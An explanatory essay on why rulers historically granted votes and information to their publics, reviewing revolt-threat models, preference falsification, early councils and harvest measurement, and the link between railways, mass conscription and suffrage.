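# How information and control technologies change governments' need for an informed and empowered public

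## Why a government might need an informed and empowered public

The combination of elected government, schools open to nearly everyone and a press that criticises officials is recent. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, finds that before 1848 only a few American states and several Swiss cantons let all men vote and held reasonably competitive elections. By 1914 about one fifth of independent states did both, and by the early 2000s around 60 percent of sovereign countries were democracies.

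People who already held power had to agree to much of this, or at least stop resisting it, and they had obvious reasons to refuse. Voters can tax the rich and dismiss ministers. A newspaper reader who learns of a famine may also learn which official ignored it. The British politician Thomas Macaulay argued in 1842 that universal suffrage was incompatible with property and civilisation, and Marx, who opposed bourgeois society, also expected the vote to endanger it. Why did rulers still share power, or let people learn things they could use against them?

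One possible reason is that governments could not get enough money, soldiers, skill or honest reporting from people they kept ignorant and powerless. If so, technology matters a great deal, because it can provide a substitute, meaning another way for a government to get what it used to get from a free and able public. Both information and control technologies can do this. An information technology is any tool that lets a government learn about people, output or officials, from writing and land surveys onward. A control technology makes it easier to watch, deter or suppress people.

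An informed public can find out what is happening and how officials behave, and its members can tell one another and the government. An empowered public can make a government pay attention by voting, going to court, striking, refusing to serve, or leaving. A public can be one without the other. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, one of the Chartists who campaigned for working men's votes in Britain, listed what those men lacked, including a hat and a dinner. They knew their situation well enough but had no vote to change it.

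What makes a country prosper may not help its ruler stay in power, so evidence that a free public makes a country richer does not show that its ruler will want one. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that even the most arbitrary dictator needs to know his subjects' changing needs, yet dictators usually end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates. This can be a sensible choice for the dictator, since a competent minister is also a possible successor.

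### Four things governments have needed from people

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews theories about why democracies arose and lasted, and covers versions of all four needs.

- Revenue: governments that raised taxes to pay for wars met demands for the vote in return.
- Soldiers: European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.
- Skilled work and invention: twentieth-century factories needed people who could read a machine's operating instructions, and install and repair it.
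- True reports about conditions and officials: Soviet planners could not process the information that a central plan required, and much earlier some rulers who could not measure a harvest relied on councils of people who knew it.

These needs change over time. Boix describes how demand for skilled workers changed as factories did. The first industrial revolution replaced artisans with unskilled workers, and the skilled share of American manufacturing workers fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. Electricity and the assembly line then raised the demand for semi-skilled and skilled workers. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and elites found universal suffrage easier to accept.

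This explanation fits the twentieth century better than the nineteenth. Britain's Reform Act of 1867 gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency at a time when, according to Boix, industry wanted mostly unskilled labour. Industry as a whole gained from schooling, but Von Knebel notes that the benefits took decades to arrive and were spread so thinly that an individual industrialist had little reason to pay for it.

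### Concession under the threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a rival explanation, in which elites gave up power because they feared losing everything, whether or not the public was useful to them. *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes the power that law and institutions assign to a group from the power a group has through its ability to use force or cause disruption. A majority without votes has none of the first kind and usually little of the second, because organising a revolt is hard. A depression, a bad harvest or a lost war can temporarily give it more of the second kind.

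If such a moment comes, the elite can offer relief at once and promise more next year. But by then the crowds may have gone home, and the elite will have no reason to keep paying. Citizens can foresee this, so they do better to revolt while they can. To stop them, the elite has to let them decide how much is shared, by giving them the vote. The vote is hard to take back because parties and unions grow up around it and will fight to keep it, and the majority may gain more control over the army. Citizens settle for the vote because a revolution would destroy much of the wealth they hope to share.

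*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) turns this into a formal model in which a serious threat of revolt arises in any period with probability q. In an invented example, redistribution is worth 1 unit a year to the poor, who value each year at nine tenths of the year before. If they have the vote, they receive redistribution every year, which is worth 10 units. Without the vote, they receive it now and then only in years when they can threaten revolt again, which is worth 1 + 9q units. If a revolution would gain them 5 units, temporary redistribution can prevent it only when q is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. Below that level, the elite must extend the vote or face revolution.

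A public that can threaten the elite often is therefore less likely to get the vote, because the elite will have to keep paying anyway, which makes its promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state long before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the franchise. These three countries and Sweden are a small sample for testing a theory, but politicians' statements offer some further support. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced reform in 1831, after two decades of riots, he said he was against universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

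Elites can also use force, as white South African governments did for decades. Repression lets them avoid concessions, but it destroys lives and property, may bring sanctions, and can end in the revolution they hoped to prevent. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy only where the poor don't believe elites' promises and elites have too much to lose from repression. Landowners should be readier to use force than industrialists, since land is easier to tax and disorder does more damage to factories than to fields. Inequality makes revolt more attractive to the poor but democracy more expensive for the rich, so countries with moderate inequality are the most likely to democratise.

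When people are unsure how strong a regime is, they may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) make this argument in *Democratization or Repression?*, drawing on Machiavelli and Tocqueville. They think it explains why Argentina's landed elite went straight to full democratisation in 1912 instead of admitting only the middle class.

Von Knebel doubts that fear was the main driver of democratization, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That seems a weak test, because private gun ownership is a poor guide to whether people can fill a capital's streets or stop its factories. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* raises a more difficult objection. It cites later research finding that states had no tax system capable of redistribution until after they extended the vote, so elites could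 hardly have offered the temporary transfers that the model compares with extending the vote. Elites may even have avoided building such a system because they feared who would use it next. The theory can still hold if concessions took some other form. South Korea, for instance, redistributed half its farmland in the 1949 reform, under threat from communists, and remained undemocratic for decades.

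In practice, it is hard to tell whether a government makes concessions because it needs the public or because it fears them. A strike frightens a government only if somebody needs the strikers' work, and a conscript army is both useful and dangerous to a ruler. The two explanations differ most clearly on timing. Concessions made out of need should follow lasting changes in taxation, war or production, even in quiet years, while those made out of fear should cluster in crises.

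### Competition between states, ideas and accident

Competition between states may favour free and educated publics even if no ruler understands why. If states with such publics grow richer and win more wars, the others will lose ground or copy them. The evidence von Knebel collects for this selection is suggestive but disputed. One study found that democratisation raised income per head by about 20 percent. Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars, though they choose their wars more carefully, which would improve any state's record. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no link between autocracy and innovation.

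Military competition ties a ruler's survival to his country's prosperity. He might prefer a poor country that he controls completely, but he may not be able to keep it beside a rich and well-armed neighbour. If he has no such neighbour, or none that wants to fight, he can govern badly for a very long time.

Ideas matter too. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that they help explain why British women got the vote, in two steps in 1918 and 1928, since the suffragettes never came near to threatening a revolution. They think ideas explain less about why poor men got it. Europeans everywhere could read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden reached full democracy only at the end of the First World War. Democracy might also be an accident, a brief parenthesis in history, as the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested in 1984, and some later forecasters also expect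 it to recede. It has had only one run, of two centuries, which is too little evidence to settle whether it is an accident.

### A simple condition for reading the cases

These accounts can all be partly true, and most historical cases mix them. The following condition is an aid to keeping track of them. It is this text's own summary and not a result from the literature. A ruler accepts an informed and empowered public when

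V − R > S − c − T

V is what a ruler gets from an informed and empowered public, and R is what he expects to lose to it. S is what he gets from substitutes for that public, and c is what those substitutes cost. T is his expected loss from revolt if he refuses people a say.

If V = 10, R = 4, S = 5, c = 2 and T = 1, the left side (V − R) is 6 and the right side (S − c − T) is 2, so the ruler accepts. If better tools then raise S to 8 and cut c to 0.5, and policing lowers T to 0, the left side is still 6 but the right side rises to 7.5, so he refuses. The public is as useful to him as before, but he now gains more from the alternative.

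Technology can also change the left side. A machine that only a literate worker can run raises V. A printing press that opponents control raises R, and probably T. Laws change the terms too. A constitution that protects the old elite lowers R, and Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why General Pinochet's constitution made democracy easier to accept in Chile. Their theory covers the case where V may be close to zero and T is large.

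Nobody can measure these quantities, so the condition can only help identify which of them changed. It also treats informing the public and empowering it as the same thing, though many rulers have wanted a public that was informed but not empowered. Finally, it describes a ruler's choice, but competition between states can remove a ruler whose choice was wrong by everyone's standards but his own.

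### Why feared rulers are badly informed

A ruler cannot simply seize true reports as he can grain and conscripts. The ruler's information problem is that people who fear punishment hide what they know and think, which leaves a repressive ruler badly informed. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Wintrobe (1998) illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for it, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really knew how to listen. The dilemma is that the more a ruler threatens people, the less he learns of their real opinions, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

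The silence also misleads everyone else. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private preference. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and penalties of taking a side against the discomfort of lying. These rewards and penalties depend on how many others seem to be on each side, because a larger opposition can better reward and protect those who join it. People do not factor in the hope of changing the regime, because one person has too little influence to change it.

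Support can then collapse very quickly. Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest whatever happens, two will join once they see two others protesting, and each of the other seven needs to see a different number of protesters, from three to nine. At first, only one person protests. But if one of the two who needed to see two protesters becomes slightly bolder and needs to see only one, that person joins, which brings in the next, and soon all ten are protesting, though hardly anyone's opinion of the government has changed.

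Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even people with strong reasons to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, told close associates that the Shah would probably survive it. The argument explains the surprise persuasively but is less useful for prediction, because people conceal the private opinions that would give warning.

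Harsher repression does not necessarily put a ruler in more danger. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that security forces also protect him directly by stopping unrest before it grows. In their model, a popular ruler always receives public signs of support, and an unpopular one receives them with a probability that rises with repression. Suppose a ruler initially has a 30 percent chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would receive signs of support only one time in ten, receiving them raises that chance to 81 percent. If fear would produce them nine times in ten, the chance rises only to 32 percent, and he learns almost nothing.

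A ruler's response to public cheers depends on how repressive his regime is. Under mild repression, he and his opponents can both believe the cheers, so his opponents leave him alone. In a very repressive state, he ignores the cheers and sends out the security forces every time, since they are already on the payroll and cost little to use. He is in danger at intermediate levels of repression, where calling out the forces costs enough that he may gamble on the cheers being sincere. A control technology that sufficiently lowers the cost of mobilising can therefore let a ruler survive without knowing what people think, although it does not help him find out whether the harvest failed or a governor is stealing.

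An autocrat can try to regain some knowledge of public opinion by allowing a little openness, but public signs of discontent reach his opponents too. Gehlbach and colleagues find that partly competitive elections can help him if he manages how much they reveal, and they suggest that Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu had no such tool. In late 1989, party officials hastily assembled a crowd in Bucharest to hear him condemn unrest in another city, and the crowd jeered. Visibly shocked, Ceauşescu discovered how unpopular he was at the same moment as everyone else in the square. He was dead within four days.

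## Councils in early states that could not measure the harvest

A ruler who lives on taxes has to ask for enough to avoid giving up income, but not so much that people revolt or move away. A king several days' ride away doesn't know how much the fields produced, and the farmers and village elders who roughly know have good reasons not to tell him.

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) argues that many early rulers shared power because they did not know how much the harvest had produced. They governed with a council or assembly whose members did not owe their positions to the ruler, an arrangement he calls early democracy. The members told the ruler what people could pay and often helped to collect it. Because he depended on them for this information, he had to listen to them even if they had no formal veto. The members could lie, but they had some reason to be truthful,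 since both sides wanted to avoid a revolt and might want defence against the same enemy.

A ruler could stop asking councils about the harvest if his own officials could measure the fields. The officials needed information technologies: writing to report over long distances and keep records, geometry to survey land, and knowledge of soils to set a higher rate for better ground. These tools raise S, the value of substitutes, in the previous section's summary condition. Stasavage concludes that the advance of civilisation made autocracy work better. A ruler without officials could instead sell the right to collect a district's taxes to private bidders, whose competing offers would give some indication of what the district was worth.

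### Huron councils, French kings and Song officials

When French missionaries reached the Huron in the early seventeenth century, the Huron lived in about twenty villages in what is now southern Ontario. Each village had a council of clan chiefs and elders, and the missionaries reported that anyone who wished could attend and speak. Above the villages were tribal councils and a council of the whole confederacy, whose decisions each tribe could ignore. Chiefs had little power to force anyone to do anything. The councils maintained village defences, settled disputes and shared out food in hard times, but they had nothing like a tax office, so the Huron are a better example of chiefs who lacked force than of chiefs who lacked information about the harvest.

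Medieval France fits the argument more closely. Historians often credit Philip the Fair (reigned 1285 to 1314) with creating a centralised royal administration, but he had only a few dozen permanent central officials and no standing army. To raise money, he had to negotiate with one local group after another.

Song China (960–1279) already had a long bureaucratic tradition. Stasavage estimates that the Han dynasty, about a thousand years earlier, had one official for every 440 people, according to a Cato Institute review of his book. Song emperors recruited officials by examination, so they did not have to rely on powerful local families to fill posts. Chinese officials had long classified soils for tax purposes, and later in the Song period some mapped their districts plot by plot. The maps became known as fish-scale maps because the plots fitted together like scales.

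Stasavage estimates that the Song state collected about 10 percent of its economy's output in 1086, and the Abbasid caliphs about 7 percent of Iraq's around 850. European kings around 1300 collected about 1 percent or less. He divides recorded central revenue by historians' estimates of total output. For France, he converts Philip's tax receipts into silver and compares them with estimates of population and income, which gives 0.49 percent. Counting income from the royal estates would raise this to 0.73 percent at most. The Iraqi figure also depends on estimated exchange rates, and another scholar's revenue estimate for 846 implies 6.2 percent.

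Errors in these estimates compound, but they would have to be enormous to close a tenfold gap. The figures leave out church tithes, but Stasavage thinks including them would not change the conclusion. A more serious problem is that the Song taxed commerce heavily, so the 10 percent figure does not measure how well officials could assess a harvest. The preceding Tang dynasty is better evidence of that ability, since it also had a high capacity to tax and relied entirely on direct taxes on production.

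Before Islam, Arabian leaders had no bureaucracy and ruled through councils, and nomads who disliked a decision could move elsewhere. When the Arabs conquered Iraq in the seventh century, they took over a tax bureaucracy that its Sasanian rulers had built about a century earlier. Caliphs then began to rule with little consultation, although the Koran recommends it. But the conquests also stretched their territory over thousands of kilometres, which would have made face-to-face councils difficult even if the Arabs had not acquired a bureaucracy.

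### Crop yields and councils in 186 societies

In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) tested the argument on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. For this sample, anthropologists chose 186 societies that had developed largely independently of one another and coded their customs. Most of the descriptions date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Nobody recorded what past rulers didn't know about their harvests, so Ahmed and Stasavage used variation in potential crop yields as a proxy. They took estimates of how many calories the best-suited crop could produce without irrigation in squares of land about ten kilometres wide, and calculated how much neighbouring squares differed. If one valley yields twice as much as the next, a ruler cannot judge the second harvest from the first.

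About 60 percent of the societies had a council at the local or central level. Ahmed and Stasavage's *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* estimates the link between yield variation and councils at 0.064 across 158 societies, after adjusting for region and geography. Variation is on a roughly logarithmic scale, so this means that a society with twice the variation was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a council, and one with ten times the variation about 15 points more likely. The link is modest, and all the variables together account for only about a tenth of the differences in which societies had councils.

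Adjusting for each society's main crop lowers the estimate to 0.052, which is no longer statistically significant, but it also shrinks the sample to 128 societies. Another test uses the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492 and changed what land could produce. Societies where these crops increased local variation more were also more likely to have councils, which makes it somewhat less likely that a fixed feature of the land explains the whole pattern. Stasavage also finds that more productive land made a central government more likely but had little effect on whether it ruled with a council.

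Ahmed and Stasavage also found that bureaucracy and councils could substitute for each other. Their evidence for this is thinner, because the sample has data on full-time officials for only half of the societies. It also describes each society at only one point in time, so it can't be used to tell whether a ruler hired officials and then dropped his council. A later section describes such a change over time in recent China, where county supervision replaced elected village heads.

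In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) scored 40 cases from 31 past societies on how widely people shared power, using texts and physical remains such as palaces and public squares. Societies whose officials earned their posts and followed set rules tended to share power more, while those whose rulers appointed relatives and allies were more autocratic. Song China does not fit this pattern well, because it chose officials by examination but was ruled by an emperor. Still, the finding suggests that the loyalty of officials matters as well as their number. Autocracy was also much more common where rulers got their income from mines, trade routes, war booty or their own estates, and so depended less on taxing local people.

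### Why a ruler who sees better can use threats

Even a ruler who knows the size of a harvest may not know why it was poor. *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman 2017) models this problem. Natural conditions are good with probability p, and a farmer gets a large harvest only if they are good and he works hard. Otherwise his harvest is small. The ruler can see the harvest but not the farmer's effort or the conditions. He also receives a signal about the conditions, such as the height of a river's flood. This signal is right with probability q, so if q is 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss.

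The ruler can pay a bonus for a large harvest. He can also threaten to evict any farmer whose harvest is small in a year when the signal was good, since that farmer appears to have been lazy. Sometimes this will punish a farmer who worked hard. Two things must go wrong for that to happen: conditions were in fact bad, which has probability 1 − p, and the signal wrongly showed that they were good, which has probability 1 − q. A hard-working farmer's chance of wrongful dismissal in any year is therefore

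(1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely (p = 0.5). With a poor signal (q = 0.6), the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or one year in five. With a much better signal (q = 0.9), it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or one year in twenty.

The ruler also loses from these mistakes, because he has to find and train a replacement and loses output in the meantime. If he loses two harvests with each dismissal, wrongful dismissals lose him an average of 0.4 harvests a year per farmer with the poor signal and 0.1 with the better one. When the signal is poor, he does best to evict nobody and rely on bonuses, which in practice gives farmers secure tenure. Once the signal is good enough, he loses little by threatening eviction. Farmers who fear eviction will work hard for a smaller bonus, so he reduces it.

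In Mayshar and colleagues' numerical example, four years in five are good, the average harvest is 1 and hard work costs the farmer 0.1. Because the farmer gets a bonus only in good years, the bonus must be at least 0.125 to make hard work worthwhile. This leaves him with an average of 0.1 more than he needs to live and work. The ruler switches to threatening dismissal when q, the accuracy of his information about growing conditions, reaches about 0.84. If q rises to 1, the farmer's surplus falls to 0.03. The ruler then makes no wrongful dismissals, and total output is the same as under secure tenure, but the ruler takes a larger share.

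The same reasoning applies to a king and his provincial governors, who can hide part of a good year's taxes. The king can threaten to dismiss a governor if he can check conditions in the province. Otherwise, he has to leave the governor in place with a larger share of the taxes.

This model of land and revenue explains how people can have some power over a ruler simply because he can't see what they are doing, and how they lose that power when he can. It does not include voting or councils.

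### Egypt and Mesopotamia

Mayshar and colleagues apply the model to three ancient farming regions.

| Region | What local elites could see | What a distant king could see | Who farmed the land | Usual form of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | A great deal | A great deal | Tenants | One central state from about 3000 BCE |
| Southern Mesopotamia | A great deal | Little | Sharecroppers | Rival city-states |
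| Northern Mesopotamia | Little | Little | Many owner-farmers | Small local centres |

In Egypt, the Nile soaked whole basins of farmland at once, so neighbouring farmers faced much the same conditions. The height of the flood also gave an early indication of the harvest, and officials were recording flood heights by the third millennium BCE. The few surviving private leases ran for only one year, as the model predicts, and the king could remove early governors from their posts. But evidence on ordinary tenants is thin, and historians fill the gaps from much later periods. The account of officials setting taxes by the flood's height comes from the Middle Ages, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs did the same.

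Farmers in southern Mesopotamia depended on canals. The leading families of each city controlled the water and knew a lot about the fields it reached. An outside conqueror did not, so he needed their cooperation. Sargon of Akkad united the region in about 2350 BCE, and his state lasted less than two centuries. The next attempt, by the kings of Ur, lasted about a century. City kings usually governed alongside councils of elders and assemblies, which Mayshar and colleagues attribute to the kings' need for people who understood the local economy.

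In northern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on irregular rain over uneven ground, and a typical centre controlled only the land within about five kilometres. Many families owned the fields they worked, but documents from the town of Nuzi show small owners regularly losing land to rich families through debt.

Communities in Egypt and Mesopotamia built irrigation systems before they had central states and continued to manage them locally. This counts against the historian Karl Wittfogel's theory that irrigation produced despots because only a strong state could build and run the canals. Mayshar and colleagues think irrigation helped rulers by making farming easier to observe. Others attribute the power of Egypt's rulers to the deserts on either side of the Nile, which made it hard for peasants to flee. Evidence from Egypt alone cannot show which explanation is right, since its farmers were both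 easy to observe and hemmed in by desert. Mayshar and colleagues argue that the desert explanation cannot account for the differences between northern and southern Mesopotamia.

Difficult terrain made it harder for rulers to assess harvests, but officials could sometimes make up for this. Stasavage describes how the Inkas ruled ten to twelve million people in mountains where yields varied greatly with altitude, using provincial governors and officials who kept records on knotted cords.

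### Who sat on the councils, and who could leave

The presence of a council is a weak measure of democracy. Visnjic (2020), in *Rediscovering Democracy*, objects that Stasavage's definition of democracy covers nearly every government that was not an autocracy, including the Roman Republic and the small Mesopotamian kingdom of Mari. He also notes that many democratic Greek cities had no direct taxes, so a ruler's need to assess harvests can hardly explain their assemblies.

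Many councils admitted only notables. Stasavage cites an estimate that two thirds of local councils had broad participation, but central ones could be much narrower. In Tlaxcala, a republic next to the Aztec capital, the council consisted of 50 to 100 titled nobles. In the Kuba kingdom of Central Africa, nobles gave their opinion of the king's proposals by moving their belts up or down. Huron women chose and removed chiefs but did not sit in the councils. A ruler who wants to know about the harvest may need to ask only a few dozen landowners, so his ignorance is a good explanation for why notables got a say but a much weaker one for why labourers did.

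Being able to leave also gave people power. In Virginia, where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, the company that ran the colony called an assembly of settlers in 1619 because it could not control people who might move away. The same shortage of workers encouraged planters to enslave Africans, who had not chosen to come and could not easily escape by blending in with the settlers. The colony badly needed both groups, but gave political rights only to the settlers, who could leave.

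Small size probably mattered less than Stasavage suggests. He finds local councils in just over half of the societies and central councils in a third, which fits his claim that councils worked best on a small scale. But Ahmed and Stasavage find no link between councils and the size of a society's territory, and Feinman and colleagues find only a weak link between population and autocracy.

War is another possible cause of representation. Naked Capitalism's *Wars Taxation and Increases in Representation* (2025) presents research by Becker and colleagues, who followed German towns for more than five centuries and found that wars led to greater representation. This is compatible with Stasavage's account, since a ruler at war needs more money and has to ask his subjects for it if he cannot assess what they can pay. Chinese emperors also fought many wars, but they had officials to collect taxes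 and so had less need to ask.

### Why England's strong state kept its parliament

England is the chief counterexample to the idea that a ruler who acquires a bureaucracy will drop his council. By the late eighteenth century, Britain had become very good at collecting taxes, and Parliament was stronger than ever. According to a history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011), British taxes took 16 to 24 percent of the country's commodity production, while China's took only about 5 percent of its national product. The British percentage would be lower as a share of all output, but the reversal since the Song is still remarkable.

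Stasavage explains this partly by the order of events. European assemblies were well established before kings built effective bureaucracies, so officials could work alongside the assemblies. This can't be the whole explanation, because France also had assemblies first, and its national assembly, the Estates General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789. In Prussia, as the Cato Institute review notes, Frederick William created a permanent army and could then rule without negotiating with assemblies.

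Outside England, European towns often sent deputies to assemblies with strict instructions and could refuse to accept what the assembly agreed. English kings were strong enough to forbid this. By the fourteenth century, they had established that members of Parliament came with full authority and that a majority decision bound everyone. A king who persuaded Parliament to grant a tax therefore had the agreement of the whole country, which made Parliament far more useful to him than an assembly whose decisions towns could reject.

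It also made Parliament more dangerous to the king, because no town could block its decisions either. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament became the supreme power, and the king could no longer use the growing tax bureaucracy to govern without it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that Parliament had "absolute despotic power". Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only a tiny fraction of the population could vote.

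## Mass armies, voting rights and modern weapons since 1800

Britain began conscripting men in 1916. Two years later, Parliament abolished the property requirements that still kept many men from voting. Events like these have led many historians to think that ordinary men gained the vote because governments needed millions of soldiers who would fight willingly.

Military technology affects how many soldiers a government needs and how easily it can put down a revolt. In the second half of the nineteenth century, railways made armies of millions possible. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful, while tanks and aircraft gave rulers a much greater advantage over crowds.

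### How railways made armies of millions possible

Before railways, wagons had to carry an army's supplies, and a large army soon ran out of food. Armies therefore mostly fed themselves from the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies famously moved quickly, partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. France first made major use of railways in war in 1859, during its campaign in Italy.

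Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured how much difference this made. They collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, including each country only for the years when it was a great power. They counted troops that the national government commanded for use against foreign enemies, and left out reserves, colonial troops and police. Governments often exaggerate the size of their armies, so wherever possible they used the number of men actually serving. They then divided by population to find the share of people each country had mobilised. Onorato and colleagues give these averages for years of war:

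| Century | Average number of troops | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries, armies grew only about as fast as populations. The two world wars account for most of the later jump.

Onorato and colleagues compared each country's wartime forces before and after 1789, 1859 and 1970. They found no clear change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. After 1859, armies were about 2 million larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, by which time cruise missiles were practical weapons, armies were about 1.2 million smaller and the share was 2 points lower.

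Many other things changed around 1859, so the researchers also looked at the length of each country's railways. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. After they accounted for track length, the jump after 1859 shrank from 2 million soldiers to about 200,000, which could easily be due to chance.

Onorato and colleagues think it unlikely that wanting big armies led governments to build more railways. They cite research on the period from 1860 to 1912, which found that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways, and that countries which did so then built less new track. They also compare Britain's forces in 1813 and 1917. The navy, which did not depend on trains to reach the enemy, grew by a little over 150 percent, while the army grew by 1,231 percent. This is a rough comparison, since Britain fought Napoleon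 largely at sea.

The finding about 1789 is surprising because many scholars date the mass army from 1793, when France's revolutionary government declared that it could oblige anyone to defend the nation. France had 732,000 soldiers the next year, twice its previous peak in 1747. But its population had grown, so the share in uniform, 2.7 percent, was only about 60 percent higher than in 1747, and it fell back to 1.7 percent a year later. Napoleon returned to an older form of conscription in which the wealthy could pay someone else to serve. His army of 1812 was the largest of the period, but the French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large.

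Nationalism may still have helped governments raise larger armies once they could supply the extra men. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that state schools teach national loyalty. They find that higher literacy went with larger armies only where railways were extensive.

The evidence that precise weapons ended the mass army is weaker. From the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a huge army west across Europe. Onorato and colleagues also found that great powers with cruise missiles mobilised between 1.3 and 3.1 percentage points less of their population in wartime, depending on which other factors the analysis included. But great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link disappears if the world wars are left out. Measures of nuclear weapons give similar results, so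 it is hard to tell whether governments replaced soldiers with better weapons or stopped fighting wars that need millions of soldiers.

### Why a government might pay soldiers with votes

France, Spain and Sweden conscripted men in the seventeenth century, long before railways, usually taking the poor and giving them no political rights. Universal conscription, under which a man could not avoid service by owning property or paying for a replacement, spread with the railways. Prussia introduced it in 1813, at least on paper, followed by Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917.

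An officer can force a conscript to the front, but he cannot easily tell how hard the man is fighting. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models this problem. In the model, soldiers fight hard only if they expect to share in the country's income afterwards, and the elite can promise them either money or the vote. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the promise of the vote is easier to believe, but here the elite fear a foreign army more than their own people.

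An invented example shows when each promise works. Suppose the elite have an income of 1 unit a year and value each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, so all their income from now on is worth 10 units. Soldiers will fight hard only if the elite give up a fifth of this, or 2 units. If the elite break their promise, soldiers will not fight hard in the next war and the country will lose it, permanently reducing the elite's income. The chance that another war will begin the following year is one in two in the year after a war, and one in twenty once peace has settled.

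| Share of elite income lost in a defeat | Expected loss from breaking the promise just after a war | Expected loss from breaking it in settled peace | What the elite can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.6 | The vote |
| 80% | 4.7 | 2.5 | Money or the vote |

Breaking the promise saves the elite 2 units, so they keep it only when they would lose more than 2 by breaking it. In the middle row, they would stop paying soldiers once peace had settled, and the soldiers know this. But the elite would still extend the vote just after the war, while they feared another one, and could not take it back once peace had settled. In the bottom row, the elite would lose so much from defeat that they would keep paying soldiers even in settled peace. They prefer paying to giving up power, so the soldiers get money and no vote. A moderate foreign threat is therefore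 the most likely to produce democracy.

Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, which built a very effective mass army, made social and economic concessions to its people but few political ones. The explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure how much the Prussian elite expected to lose in a defeat.

### Suffrage laws in wartime

The dates of suffrage laws seem to support the theory only partly. Ticchi and Vindigni point out that Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden all gave the vote to men and women in 1918 or 1919, and that France, Italy and Belgium completed universal suffrage between 1946 and 1948. Britain mobilised about 13 percent of its population in the First World War, and France and Germany about 20 percent. But Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in that war, as was Denmark, which adopted universal suffrage in 1915. Their governments were not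 rewarding men for fighting, though they may have feared being drawn into the war or worried about the revolutions elsewhere.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, made a broader test. They examined countries in years when some men still had no vote, which gave them 1,371 observations and 47 occasions when a government extended the vote to poorer men. The first was in Portugal in 1834 and the last in Brazil in 1985. After adjusting for income, urbanisation, rural inequality and other differences, they estimated the chance of an extension in any one year:

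- about 1.5 percent without conscription, in war or peace
- 2.3 percent with conscription in peacetime
- 11.9 percent with conscription in wartime

Conscription had no effect on laws that gave the vote only to women. Governments hardly ever conscripted women, so this result makes it less likely that general enthusiasm for reform explains the pattern. The wartime estimate must rest on few cases, because there were only 47 extensions of the vote in total.

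The test also helps to show whether governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers or because they feared an armed public. If fear was the reason, they should have made concessions when the fighting stopped and the soldiers came home, and they should have offered wider reforms as well as votes. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to full democracy, even just after a war, and conclude that governments were compensating men for the risk of being killed. Germany in 1918 is an important exception, since its people got a democratic republic after the empire collapsed in defeat and revolution.

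Conscription can explain only part of the expansion of voting rights in Britain. Parliament extended the vote to many more men in 1867 and 1884, when there was no conscription. In 1918, two years after conscription began, the Representation of the People Act gave the vote to more men and to women over 30 who met a small property requirement. Ingesson and colleagues think women gained the vote mainly because of their work for the war effort, and Ticchi and Vindigni also treat women's suffrage as a return for such work. But the age limit excluded younger women, however much they had contributed.

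In Canada, the exchange of votes for military service was more direct. The government needed conscripts in 1917, but conscription was unpopular. The Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and soldiers under 21. Fear of revolution is unlikely to explain why nurses were included.

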